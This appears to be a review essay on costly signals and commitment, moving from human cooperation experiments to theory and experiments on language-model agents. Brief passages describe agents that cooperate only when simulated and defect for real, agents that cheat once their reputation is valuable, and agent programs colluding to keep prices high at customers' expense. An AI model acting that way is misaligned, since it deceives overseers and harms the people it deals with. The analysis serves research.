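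The high-cost signal was the most successful in that basic competition. Players who burned 30 cents to send it contributed 83% of their remaining money and earned $3.71 on average, the most of any group in the experiment. Their teams won 78% of the simulated contests, even though they started with less to contribute. But only 29 of the 156 players offered this signal chose it, so the estimate is uncertain, and most cooperators turned it down. Lang, Chvaja and Purzycki note that outside the laboratory, where team sizes vary, a small, highly committed group could lose to a larger, less cooperative one.

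Of the results in the four experiments, this one best fits the historical link between severe rites and frequent warfare. But when the cost came out of the bonus, more people signalled at 30 cents, including selfish ones, and the high-cost teams did worse. Competition alone doesn't make a heavy sacrifice worthwhile. It may matter that the sacrifice weakens the team as well as the person making it, because anyone who accepts that must expect a lot from their teammates.

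Willingness to make sacrifices for one's own team evidently doesn't imply goodwill towards everyone. Some of the winners' earnings came at the losers' expense, and signallers were also more willing than others to harm the other team directly. After deciding on their contributions, players could give up an extra dollar to remove $2 from the opposing pool. In the basic competition, 44% of signallers and 31% of others did so. When the cost came from the bonus, the figures were 48% and 33%. Nobody could profit from this, because the dollar could bring back at most 95 cents.

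### Paying does not make people cooperative

People who go through something unpleasant to join a group may become more committed to it as a result. In a 1959 experiment, Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills made some women read sexual words aloud before they could join a discussion group. These women later rated the group more highly than women who had gone through a milder initiation. Psychologists' explanation, called effort justification, is that people find it uncomfortable to think they suffered for nothing, so they decide the group was worth it.

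The experiment with assigned groups tested whether something similar happens when people burn money. If it does, signalling groups should contribute more even when their members never chose to signal. The signalling groups contributed 58% of their remaining money and the ordinary groups 55%, a difference that could be due to chance. When players chose for themselves, the differences were between 13 and 20 percentage points. Assigned signallers were also no more willing than members of ordinary groups to spend a dollar on harming the other team.

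Signalling may have had a small effect. The chance of contributing nothing was 5% in the signalling groups and 11% in the ordinary ones, and selfish players raised their average contribution from 39% to 45%, but neither difference was statistically reliable. Even if both are real, they were too small to make up for the burned money, and the assigned signalling groups ended up poorer.

Losing 30 cents is a poor substitute for a painful rite such as a procession or a hazing, which involves strong emotion and a shared memory that may change how people feel about one another. But Lang, Chvaja and Purzycki also cite a 2022 study of university fraternities by Aldo Cimino and Benjamin Thomas, which found no reliable link between the severity of hazing and later commitment to the fraternity.

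Random assignment also removed the information in the signal, because players assigned to burn money learn nothing about one another. Players who choose to burn money can infer that their teammates chose to do so too, and a cooperator may contribute more with such teammates. The experiment shows that burning money has little effect by itself, but it can't show how much of the usual difference comes from signallers being more generous and how much from their trusting one another.

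The averages suggest that trust added little in these one-round games. In the basic competition, where people sorted themselves into groups, players contributed about 54% of their remaining money overall. When the researchers assigned the groups instead, players contributed 56 or 57%. Sorting put the generous players together but didn't make players more generous overall. This comparison is rough because the two experiments used different people. Sorting might raise total contributions in a longer game, where cooperators who meet free-riders gradually stop contributing.

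A different kind of cost can change behaviour. In *Endogenous group formation via unproductive costs* (2013), Aimone, Iannaccone, Makowsky and Rubin let people join groups in which the money they kept for themselves earned a lower return. In the standard public goods game, a person loses 50 cents by contributing a dollar instead of keeping it. If a group's rules reduce the value of a kept dollar to 60 cents, that loss falls to 10 cents. Free-riders have the most to lose by joining such a group, and anyone who does join has less reason to hold back.

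Aimone and colleagues found that free-riders tended to avoid the groups with reduced returns, and that members of those groups contributed more and ended up better off. The reduced returns work like the rules of Iannaccone's strict churches, which make outside activities less attractive.

### Why the success of low costs troubles the theory

In two of the three American experiments in which players could choose, the 5-cent signal sorted people better than the 30-cent one. This is harder to explain than the fact that a cheap signal can leave a group richer, which is expected because any cost beyond what deters free-riders is waste.

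Without competition, 45% of cooperators and 20% of selfish players chose the signal when it cost 5 cents, compared with 38% and 33% when it cost 30 cents. The higher cost attracted more selfish players, although it should have deterred them. The gap between the two groups shrank from 25 points to 5, almost the exact reverse of the Czech result. In the experiment with the separate bonus, the signal again separated cooperators from selfish players better at the low cost, while in the basic competition there was no clear difference.

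The game lasted one round, so nobody could retaliate, and a free-rider's best choice is fairly easy to work out. The figures below use the average contributions implied by the simulated earnings.

| Cost of the signal | Gain from joining for someone who contributes nothing | Gain from joining for someone who contributes everything |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 38 cents | 41 cents |
| 30 cents | −20 cents | −5 cents |

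Both types should have joined at 5 cents, and both should have stayed out at 30 cents. Selfish players instead joined more often at 30 cents, when joining would lose them money, than at 5 cents. Most of them stayed out at 5 cents even though they could have gained more than the cost of joining.

Players had to guess what others would do, and they may have guessed wrong. Lang, Chvaja and Purzycki suggested that selfish players expected a 30-cent signal, but not a 5-cent one, to attract many cooperators worth exploiting. They then tested this in the experiment with the separate bonus by asking players what they expected. On average, players thought signallers would contribute only about 3% more than others, and neither the cost nor the type of player made a detectable difference. An advantage that small is worth at most about 9 cents to a teammate, which would justify paying 5 cents but not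 30. This may explain why the high cost put off cooperators, but not why it attracted selfish players.

The first game may also have measured people's intentions imperfectly. In the basic competition, some players whom the researchers had classified as selfish chose the 30-cent signal and then contributed everything. If the classification is often wrong, a signal can sort players better than it appears to.

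The researchers also wondered why so many cooperators never signalled. They expected trusting and forgiving people to see less need for it, but questionnaires on both traits did not predict who signalled. Uncertainty about a particular partner may matter more than a general tendency to trust. *Social metacognition drives willingness to commit* (2023) found that people who were less confident about what their partner in a prisoner's dilemma would do were more willing to make a costly commitment. In a second experiment, with 31 people, willingness rose when partners were made harder to predict. American adults who expect most strangers to play fairly with a couple of dollars at stake may see little reason to pay for a signal.

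### Quick and slow decisions

The best cost for a signal may also depend on how people decide. Lang, Ružičková and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberative processes underlying commitment signaling for cooperative assortment*, ran three studies with 2,223 people. Some players had to choose quickly whether to signal, and others had to wait before choosing.

Under time pressure, only a high-cost signal distinguished cooperators from selfish players, but the people who chose it did not consistently contribute more afterwards. When players had time to think, cooperators chose the low-cost signal more often than selfish players did and also contributed more.

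A signal is useful to other members only if it predicts what the signaller will do in the game. The quick choices failed to do this, even though people inclined to cooperate tended to make them. LEVYNA, the laboratory behind the research, takes the result under time pressure as a sign that intuition may help keep costly signals stable. Lang, Ružičková and colleagues put more emphasis on deliberation and conclude that cooperators choose a signal whose cost suits its likely benefit. That agrees with the low-cost results from the American experiments, but it makes severe ritual harder to explain, because a cooperator who weighs costs against benefits would rarely choose it.

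### Signals that take time

In another series of studies, players signalled by doing a boring task, which did not reduce the money they had for the game. Kundtová Klocová, Čellárová and colleagues (2024), in *Biased cost and benefit estimations facilitate the effectiveness of cooperative costly signals*, asked Americans to copy out text for either 90 seconds or ten minutes if they wanted to join a signalling group. Before choosing, players estimated how long the task would take them and how much the members of each group would contribute.

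Cooperators expected to benefit more from joining than selfish players did. This difference helped explain who signalled, but only when the task was short. The researchers concluded that even a short task is enough. Because the signal guarantees nothing, someone asked to spend ten minutes on the task has to be very confident that the other members will be generous.

This confidence may not be justified. In *Differential cost-benefit estimation stabilizes cooperative benefits of commitment signals*, Lang (2025) describes three studies with 1,341 people and reports that committed players in the first study joined because they overestimated the benefits. Free-riders who faked the signal earned the most. Likewise, a free-rider in the Czech game would have done better in the high-cost signalling group. Such a signal works only while selfish people underestimate what they could gain from it, and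 in a longer game they might learn how much that is.

The researchers then gave the signal a religious meaning. In one experiment, 473 religious and secular Americans could join a group by copying out the names of the books of the Bible. Being religious strongly predicted who accepted the ten-minute task, but not the short one, so here the longer task did sort people better. Expectations about other members' contributions didn't explain the difference, and Kundtová Klocová and colleagues suspect that believers got something else out of the task.

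Lang's third study supports this, since committed members saw benefits in a religious signal that outsiders did not. Sosis's explanation, that believers see the cost itself as lower, had less support. In experiments in both Spain and the United States, Christians gave higher estimates of a religious signal's cost than secular participants did. Tamils in Mauritius likewise gave the higher estimate of the Kavadi's monetary cost.

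It is less clear whether religious signals of this kind identify cooperative people. Lang (2024) reported in *Signaler psychology* that the religious signal sorted people by religious commitment, but that signallers did not contribute more to the pool. A year later, Lang reported that costly religious signals deterred outsiders and made cooperation among believers profitable and resistant to free-riders. The later account covers more of the project and is more favourable to the theory. Still, the earlier result shows that a signal can reliably sort people by something other than willingness to cooperate, such as devoutness, and a devout group benefits from this sorting only if its members also contribute.

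LEVYNA concludes more broadly that a signal's stability depends on how people perceive its costs and benefits, as well as on its actual cost. If so, no single percentage of a person's money will be the right cost for every group. Ten minutes of copying can be too much for strangers playing for a few dollars but acceptable to believers who find the copying worthwhile in itself.

### How observers respond

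In other experiments, people judged someone who had already made a sacrifice. Hall, Cohen and colleagues (2015), in *Costly signaling increases trust, even across religious affiliations*, showed Christians descriptions of Christians and Muslims, some of whom gave to religious charities or obeyed religious food rules. These sacrifices increased trust in members of both religions, though one might expect devotion to another religion to reduce it.

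Donating to charity is generous, so observers have a reason to trust the donor even if they don't care what the donation cost. The food rules are a better test because keeping them helps nobody else. But observers may still have been responding to self-discipline or consistency, as Americans did when they judged a vegetarian who refused meat.

Chvaja and colleagues compared religious and secular sacrifices in five studies using the pilgrimage to Santiago de Compostela in Spain. Some people walk the route for religious reasons and others as a long hike, so the physical effort can be the same. According to LEVYNA, the studies found that pilgrims regard physical effort as central to being a pilgrim, and that observers considered long-distance pilgrims and hikers more trustworthy, especially in a religious context. Religious people also trusted religious signallers more than secular people trusted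 secular ones.

According to Lang and colleagues' summary of the results, people most trusted those who walked to Santiago, followed by those who went to Mass and then those who took part in a secular activity. The difference in trust between the walkers and the churchgoers was smaller than that between the churchgoers and the secular group, even though walking to Santiago takes far more effort than attending Mass. Most of the extra trust therefore came from an act that takes fairly little effort, much as Power found in Indian villages.

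These results suggest that a group seeking a good reputation has little reason to demand extreme sacrifices, provided that observers don't care whether a cheat could also have made smaller ones. They don't show whether the pilgrims or the donors deserved the trust.

### Small stakes and short games

Players in the American experiments earned between $3 and $4 on average, and the larger sacrifice was 30 cents, so they risked far less than a soldier or hunter who chooses an unreliable companion. Lang, Chvaja and Purzycki point out that behaviour with small stakes often resembles behaviour with larger ones, but they also think higher stakes might lead more people to signal, because being betrayed would then cost more than signalling.

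The games were also too short to test one of the main explanations for honest signals, that only people who plan to stay can recover the cost. The American games had one round. The Czech game had five, but members paid again before each round, so staying longer did not spread the cost over more rounds. Players also knew when the game would end, and on average they contributed 62% of their remaining money in the first round and 36% in the last. No group could expel a member who gave nothing.

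The sorting is more impressive because it occurred among anonymous strangers with no future together, but these conditions may also understate what a large sacrifice can do. For a sincere member, a hard initiation followed by twenty years of membership brings much more benefit relative to the sacrifice than giving up 15% of the money in every round. None of these experiments included a single large sacrifice followed by long membership.

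The instructions may also explain part of the result. They said that members of the signalling group made a sacrifice to demonstrate their intention to contribute. A cooperative player may have chosen the group because of this description and regarded the 5 cents as trivial. Participants in a real ritual rarely get such a clear explanation.

The experiments from 2022 and 2024 can't rule out that a free declaration of intentions would have worked as well, because players could only choose between a costly signal and no signal. The 5-cent cost sorted people even though a free-rider could gain several times that amount by paying it, so a free declaration might have sorted them too. If a third group with the same description but no cost attracted the same people, the payment in the other groups would have been unnecessary.

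## Theory of commitment between software agents

Theories of honest ritual take for granted that worshippers suffer from their own sacrifices, can make them only for themselves and remain recognisable afterwards. These assumptions mostly don't hold for software. However, it is sometimes possible to read a program's decision rule, unlike a worshipper's.

| | Worshipper | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the cost | The person who sends the signal | Usually the owner |
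| Whether it hurts | Yes, perhaps less for believers than for outsiders | A payment only lowers a balance |
| Whether identity persists | One body and one past | The owner can rename, edit or delete it |
| How many one payment can cover | One person | Any number of copies |
| Whether others can inspect the decision rule | No | Yes, if the owner discloses it |

Even though the owner bears the cost, a payment can be informative if the owner has already decided whether the agent will cheat, because the payment then reveals something about the owner's plans. But owners of agents built on language models can't always predict what their agents will do, and when they can't, the payment doesn't reveal it either.

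Sosis explains honest ritual by arguing that a sacrifice feels lighter to a believer. This has no obvious counterpart among software agents, since an honest program and a cheating one both lose 5 when they burn 5. The payment can separate them only if they gain different amounts from it, as in the worked example, where a member had five rounds to recover the cost and a visitor had one.

That in turn requires partners to recognise a program from one round to the next. An owner can prevent this by giving a cheating program a new name, or by putting a different program behind a trusted name. To address the second problem, Baxi (2026), in *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, proposes a registry that stores a hash of each agent's design and weights. The hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the model, and any alteration would cancel the agent's certification. However, Chan and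 colleagues point out that instances of the same model can behave differently for different users, so partners would also need to know what instructions the owner had given.

### One payment for many copies

In the worked example, a joining cost of 5 kept out a visitor who could gain 4 by cheating once. Suppose the visitor is a program, and its owner makes 100 copies that all show the same receipt. If each copy cheats one member, the owner gains 400 after paying 5, so the joining cost no longer keeps cheaters out.

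Raising the charge doesn't solve the problem. The group would have to charge more than 400 to deter this owner, but an honest owner with one agent gains only 10 from membership. An honest owner with 100 agents would gain 1,000 and could afford the charge, so the signal would favour large owners over small ones. A cheat could also respond by making more copies.

The group can restore the signal by demanding a separate payment of 5 from each copy, because 100 copies then cost 500 and bring in only 400. This requires the group to notice when two copies use the same receipt, and to stop one registered name from dealing with many partners before the first of them can report a problem. Some costs can't be charged separately to each copy. Training a model may be very expensive, but the developer pays for it once and every copy can point to the expense.

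Chan and colleagues describe a related problem called a Sybil attack, in which one person creates many fake identities to undermine a network, such as an online voting system. They suggest linking agents to a legally recognised person or company, whose identity could be visible only to authorised parties. A group could then count the owners behind its agents instead of the agents' names.

### What a deposit changes

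Suppose the group asks for a deposit D instead of a burned cost, and detects cheating with probability p. A visitor who cheats once gains 4 and loses pD on average, so the deposit deters cheating when

pD > 4

If the group detects 80% of cheating, any deposit above 5 is enough. With a deposit of 6, a cheat can expect 4 − 0.8 × 6 = −0.8.

An honest member gets the 6 back, so it loses only the use of the money in the meantime and risks the holder keeping it by mistake. If the use of the money is worth 1% a round, five rounds cost 0.3. A 2% chance that the holder wrongly keeps the 6 costs another 0.12 on average. The member therefore keeps about 9.6 of the 10 that membership is worth, compared with 5 after burning 5.

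Poor detection makes this advantage smaller. If the group catches only one cheat in five, the deposit has to exceed 20. Honest members then have more money locked up and lose more in each wrongful forfeiture, and some can't raise the money. Members also have to trust whoever holds the deposits, since a holder with 6 from each of 100 members could steal 600.

A deposit is particularly useful where agents can easily take new names, because an agent that cheats and disappears loses the money. But a single deposit can't cover 100 copies any better than a single burned cost can, because the copies would gain 400 and forfeit at most 6. The deposit has to grow with the amount an agent could take.

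### When a good reputation makes cheating more tempting

Reputation can also deter cheating, since an agent that cheats loses future business. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) shows why this may fail with a successful agent. Customers bring more business to an agent with better ratings and a longer record, which makes its reputation more valuable but also increases how much of their money it could take by cheating.

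In their model, an agent handles business worth v in each round. An honest agent earns a fee of f per dollar. A dishonest one takes a larger share, θ, and then starts again with a poor reputation or a new identity. The agent values the next round at β times the present one. The market may also demand a deposit of κ per dollar of business, which a cheat always loses, and each dollar locked up costs the agent a per round. If reputations change very slowly, honesty is the better choice when

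(f − aκ)v / (1 − β) ≥ (θ − κ)v + E

The left side is the present value of all future fees, minus the cost of locking up the deposit. The right side is the gain from one betrayal plus E, where E is the value of starting again minus the price of a new identity.

The table applies this condition to values from Gatta and colleagues' simulations, scaled so that the busiest agent handles $1,000 a round. The fee is 6%, a cheat can take 70%, and β is 0.9. A new identity costs $50 and attracts only $10 of business a round. Locking up a dollar costs 3 cents a round.

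| Market rules | $400 of business: honest | $400: betray | $800 of business: honest | $800: betray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deposit | $240 | $235 | $480 | $515 |
| No deposit, free new identity | $240 | $343 | $480 | $623 |
| 20% deposit | $216 | $155 | $432 | $355 |

Without a deposit, each dollar of business per round is worth 60 cents in present and future fees to an agent that stays honest, and 70 cents to one that steals. A small agent stays honest only because it would lose about $45 by starting again. Once its business exceeds roughly $446 a round, the extra 10 cents per dollar from stealing outweighs that loss, so an agent could behave well for years and then cheat when its business grew large enough. This result depends on β, the weight the agent gives to the future. If β were 0.95, each dollar of business would be worth $1.20 in fees, and a better reputation would make the agent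 more honest.

If a new identity is free, this agent gains by cheating whatever its level of business, and gains again by cheating under each new name. Gatta and colleagues build on 2001 work by Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick, who studied the harm to society from pseudonyms that are easy to replace. The registry standard ERC-8004 gives an agent a lasting name but doesn't by itself tie that name to an owner who can be held responsible.

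A market should not necessarily keep cheats under their old names. An agent with a long record may keep much of its business after cheating and receiving a bad rating. In the simulations, forcing a cheat to start from almost nothing generally deterred more betrayal than letting it continue with a damaged reputation. New identities weaken discipline when they are easy to get and can build up a reputation quickly.

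The 20% deposit makes honesty the better choice at both levels of business. In this example, about 8% would be enough, even for the busiest agent. If the agent cared only about the current round, the deposit would have to be about 61%, so reputation greatly reduces the required deposit. A market that misses some betrayals would need a larger deposit than in the model.

Honest agents bear part of the expense. In the example, the 20% deposit takes a tenth of their income. Gatta and colleagues also find that a larger deposit never increases the effort an honest agent puts into its service and may reduce it, because extra business becomes less profitable and so good ratings are worth less. They recommend a deposit no larger than deterrence requires. A market could also pay interest on the deposit, or accept assets that have few other uses.

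### Programs that read each other

Deposits and reputations work only if someone notices cheating after it happens. Programs can instead read each other's code before acting. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) studied a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the players submit programs that choose for them. He described a program that cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

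Suppose both players submit it. Each program compares the two texts, finds that they match and cooperates, so each player gets 3 points. If one player submits any other program, the texts don't match and the other player's program defects. The player who switched then gets 1 point for defecting or 0 for cooperating, both less than 3. Neither player can gain by switching, so cooperation is an equilibrium, even though they meet only once and have no deposit or reputation to lose.

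In the ordinary game, a player's choice can't affect what the other player does. Here the program a player submits affects the other player's action, so a player can't switch to defection and still expect cooperation. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, because a player facing a program that always defects can do no better than defect too.

Tennenholtz extended the idea to any number of players and any finite game. If all the programs match, they carry out an agreed plan. If one player submits a different program, the other programs hold that player to the lowest payoff they can enforce. This can support any plan that independent choices can produce and that gives every player at least that minimum payoff.

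Such a plan needn't be fair. In *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld gives an example in which one player cooperates 60% of the time and the other always cooperates. With the usual payoffs, the first player averages 3.8 points and the second 1.8. The second accepts this because any other program would get it at most 1. The first could lower its cooperation rate to one third, at which point the second would lose nothing by refusing.

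The programs shown must also be the ones that act. If an owner can show one program and run another, or override the program's choice at the last moment, reading the code is no better than hearing a promise. Owners may also have reasons to keep their code secret. Oesterheld notes that trading firms usually don't want competitors to know how their trading programs work.

### Making program equilibrium less fragile

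Exact matching breaks very easily. Two programs that follow the same rule will defect against each other if one has an extra space, or if one says "if the programs are the same, cooperate; otherwise, defect" and the other says "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise, cooperate". *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of one program in C++ and another in Python. Owners who can talk beforehand could agree on a text, but programs written separately by strangers would almost never match.

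Looser tests of an opponent's code are easy to fool. Oesterheld recalls an earlier tournament in which some programs looked for particular words in their opponents' code. As he remembers it, the winner contained such words and defected anyway. Defectors exploited the same weakness in the simulations of cheap signals by copying whatever marker elicited cooperation.

One fix is for each program to look for a proof of what the other will do. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) introduced a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates, and defects otherwise. When two such programs meet, each decision seems to depend on the other, but Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, avoids this circularity.

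Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. If a proof of P existed, each program would find it and cooperate, which would make P true. The code alone is enough to prove this conditional. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. So a proof of P exists, and both programs find it and cooperate. The original program might search forever, but the bounded version from 2016 stops after a limited search and still cooperates if the limit is high enough.

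Oesterheld (2018) proposed a simpler repair in *Robust program equilibrium*. His program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, say 10%. Otherwise it simulates how its opponent would act against it and copies that action. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another. The chain ends after ten programs on average, when one cooperates without simulating its opponent, and each earlier program copies that choice. Against this program, one that always defects gets 5 points 10% of the time and 1 point otherwise, an average of 1.4, so its owner would do better to submit one that cooperates.

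The two repairs, proofs and simulation, also work together. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that, with suitable settings, three programs based on proofs and the one based on simulation all cooperate with one another. The program that requires an exact copy defects against all four. Owners therefore don't have to agree on a method in advance, as long as they each choose one of the four.

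It is less clear how well this theory applies to current AI agents. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible. Simulating the network only requires running it, but an agent that can tell when it is being simulated can cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real encounter.

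Simulation also becomes harder with three players. If each program simulates both others 90% of the time, every simulation starts 1.8 more on average, so the number of simulations grows without limit. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, which fix in advance how many levels of simulation they run. They prove that without shared random numbers, simulation can't support every outcome that Tennenholtz's exact matching can.

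Language models may offer a less exact way to read code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses them to infer what an opponent's program will do, without a formal proof. This approach should still work if the program contains a stray space or is written in a different programming language. But it also gives a dishonest owner a reason to write code that a language model will misread.

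### The commitment folk theorem

Reading code is one of many ways to make a commitment depend on someone else's. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with lawyers. A divorcing couple face a prisoner's dilemma in which each can be cooperative or aggressive, and each may hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible lawyer cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, they get 3 points each. If one switches to a tough lawyer or has no lawyer, the other's flexible lawyer turns aggressive, and the spouse who switched gets at most 1 point.

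In general, each player i chooses a device dᵢ from a set Dᵢ. A rule R turns every pair of devices into a pair of actions:

R(d₁, d₂) = (s₁, s₂)

Player i then receives the payoff uᵢ(s₁, s₂). Each device responds to the other device, not to the action it produces. This avoids contradictions. For example, if two shops each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices could satisfy both advertisements.

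Let σ₁ and σ₂ be the players' strategies, which may involve chance, and write −i for the opponent of player i. The least that player i can be sure of getting, even if the opponent does everything possible to prevent it, is

vᵢ = min over σ₋ᵢ of max over σᵢ of uᵢ(σ₁, σ₂)

In the prisoner's dilemma, this is 1 point. The theorem says that every finite two-player game has a set of voluntary devices with the following property. For any lottery γ over pairs of actions that satisfies

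uᵢ(γ) ≥ vᵢ for both players

some equilibrium of the game with devices gives the players u₁(γ) and u₂(γ) on average. "Voluntary" means that either player can still play the original game without a commitment. Economists call such results folk theorems after a similar one about repeated games, but here the players need to meet only once.

The lottery matters when the best outcome requires taking turns. Suppose two players can each fight or give way. If both fight, each gets 2, and if both give way, each gets nothing. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If a fair coin decides who gives way, each player gets 5 on average. If each player's program randomises separately, the most they can both get on average is 3.125.

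The devices in the theorem produce the coin toss without a referee. Each player submits a description of the lottery, a number between 0 and 1, and an action to use if the descriptions differ. If the descriptions match, the devices add the two numbers, drop the whole part and use the remaining fraction to pick the outcome. As long as one player picks their number at random, all fractions are equally likely, so the other player can't rig the result.

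Kalai and colleagues present these devices as mathematical constructs, which may not be natural in real life. The theorem also allows so many equilibria that players could easily choose incompatible contracts. Cheap talk lets players discuss which contract to sign, which is useful because both lose if they sign different ones.

A further difficulty in *Agentic Commerce World* was that the buying agent and the merchant's agent did not know each other's price limits. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the theory to devices that reveal private information only under agreed conditions. For example, each agent might disclose its limit only if the other does.

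### Uses and limits of commitment devices

Chan and colleagues suggest that agents could use assurance contracts to fund shared projects. Under such a contract, nobody pays unless enough people join, as on the fundraising site Kickstarter. In the earlier public goods game, suppose a contract collects the $10 from each player only if all four sign. Each player then ends with $20 if everyone signs and keeps $10 otherwise, so signing can't lead to a loss, and nobody can free-ride on the other three.

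Agents could also promise to avoid a risky activity as long as others avoid it. Chan and colleagues imagine agents that run AI companies agreeing not to build systems above a certain capability level without adequate safeguards. Such an agreement would need reliable evidence of what each company was building, which is much harder to get than evidence that four payments have arrived.

Many human commitments rely on the threat of courts or public disapproval, and Chan and colleagues doubt that language-model agents will respond reliably to those threats. Changing an agent's weights so that it keeps a promise doesn't guarantee that the promise will be kept, since the user can shut the agent down. Money already in escrow stays committed even if that happens. But an agent may misunderstand its user and commit funds to a project the user doesn't support, and a device that prevents the user from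 breaking a promise also makes such a mistake harder to correct.

### The same deposit can protect a cartel

None of these calculations depends on whether cooperation benefits anyone else. Kalai and colleagues' theorem includes only the two players' payoffs, and the customers in the earlier example of two merchant agents were not players. Either merchant could gain $2,000 by undercutting a partner who kept prices high. If the merchants detect 80% of undercutting, a deposit above $2,500 makes it unprofitable, and the cartel holds together at its customers' expense.

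A commitment device can keep prices high even when it looks like a benefit to customers. If two shops each promise to match any competitor's price, neither can win customers by cutting its own, because the other's price falls at once. Kalai and colleagues note that such clauses can sustain the price a monopolist would charge. Two merchants could get the same result by using programs that keep prices high only when the other merchant's program is identical.

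A deposit can also deter a cartel if an outsider holds it and keeps it on proof of collusion. Each merchant earns $2,000 more when both collude than when both undercut. If the outsider can prove collusion a quarter of the time, a deposit above $8,000 makes colluding unprofitable.

This deposit is more than three times as large as the cartel's own because a cartel member only has to see that a partner's price has fallen, while the outsider has to show that high prices result from collusion and not, for instance, from high costs. Merchants who have never colluded must also lock up the $8,000 and risk losing it by mistake. If the outsider could read the merchants' programs, collusion would be easier to prove and the deposit could be smaller. The merchants could prevent this if they were able to show their programs only to each other.

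## Experiments on cooperation between language-model agents

Language models may not behave as the theory of rational agents predicts. They can fail to find an equilibrium proven to exist, or cooperate because of patterns learned from human text. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four arrangements that should make cooperation worthwhile for selfish agents and measured how well language models used each one.

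### Four ways to make cooperation pay

The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The researchers instructed each model to maximise its own points. The models played a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a three-player public goods game, and a trust game in which one player can invest and the other can share the returns. The fourth game was the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, and if the prices differ, the player who named more gives $2 to the other. A player earns more by undercutting the other by a dollar than by matching their price, so rational players end up at $2.

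Without any further arrangement, the newer models nearly always defected. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it free-rode in about 80% of cases.

In the first arrangement, repetition, the same players met again and saw the last three rounds. Each round had an 80% chance of leading to another, so a game lasted five rounds on average. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who always cooperate expect 5 × 2 = 10 points each. A player who defects from the start gets 3 points in the first round and, if the partner never cooperates again, 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 3 + 4 = 7.

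In the reputation condition, players changed partners every round but saw each new partner's record. A fuller version also showed the records of that partner's earlier partners, and of those partners' own partners.

With mediation, players could delegate their decision to a program whose rule everyone knew. A suitable rule is to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. Under this rule, a player never does worse by delegating than by choosing for themselves.

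Finally, players could sign a contract under which a defector pays the other player. With a payment of 2, defecting against a cooperator yields 3 − 2 = 1, less than the 2 from cooperating. Cooperating with a defector yields 0 + 2 = 2, more than the 1 from defecting, because the payments cancel if both defect. Any payment above 1 makes cooperating the better choice whatever the other player does. A contract took effect only if the players accepted it, which matters because the economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed in 2005 that payments each player commits to unilaterally don't produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

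Tewolde and colleagues prove one theorem for all four arrangements. Let s* be an equilibrium of the original game, such as mutual defection, and let a be a set of actions that every player prefers:

uᵢ(a) > uᵢ(s*) for every player i

Each arrangement then has an equilibrium in which the players receive the payoffs from a. For repetition and reputation, this also requires a high enough chance of another round. In the proof, players follow a until someone deviates, and then everyone switches to s*. This threat is credible because no player gains by departing alone from s*.

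The full result for reputation requires the longer records, because an observer who sees only that someone defected can't tell whether they were cheating or punishing a cheat. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium in these games under every arrangement, so experiments are needed to find out how language models behave.

### What the models did

In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation that started with equal numbers of each model and repeatedly increased the share of those that scored well.

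| Arrangement | Average score | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, longer records | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The gap between contracts and reputation is large, but mediation and repetition differ by an amount within the margins of error, so which of the two ranks higher is uncertain.

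Selection helped because it removed models that played badly. Under mediation, for example, GPT-4o scored only 0.24, partly because it often failed to delegate. The models did not learn in this simulation; only their shares changed, much as customers might abandon an agent that keeps losing money.

Cooperation was much weaker when partners changed than when the same players met again. The models punished 80% to 100% of partners who had defected in the previous round by defecting against them. But they were also less likely to cooperate with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record. A good record therefore helped an agent less than it should have, which is discouraging for agents that mostly deal with strangers.

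In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that models understand some arrangements more easily than others. A contract states the new payoffs, whereas agents have to interpret a reputation record, and these agents had no way to agree on what counted as good conduct. Tewolde also cautions that the ranking applies only to these versions of each arrangement. A reputation system with explicit norms might do better.

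Contracts could also benefit some players more than others. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned from full cooperation without payments. Since payments only move points between players, the extra points came from the others. Claude averaged 0.56, though its score varied widely between games. Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes overly nice to models that defected.

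### An earlier trial of contracts

Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested contracts between GPT-4 agents in *Get It Cooperating*. In each round, one agent could propose a contract requiring anyone who behaved selfishly to pay the others, and the agents then voted on it.

In the prisoner's dilemma, contracts tripled the average reward from 10 to 30. In a public goods game, they raised it by 40%, and the agents contributed everything in eight of the ten runs. In one run, however, an agent rejected the contracts and free-rode. Other agents copied it, and contributions fell.

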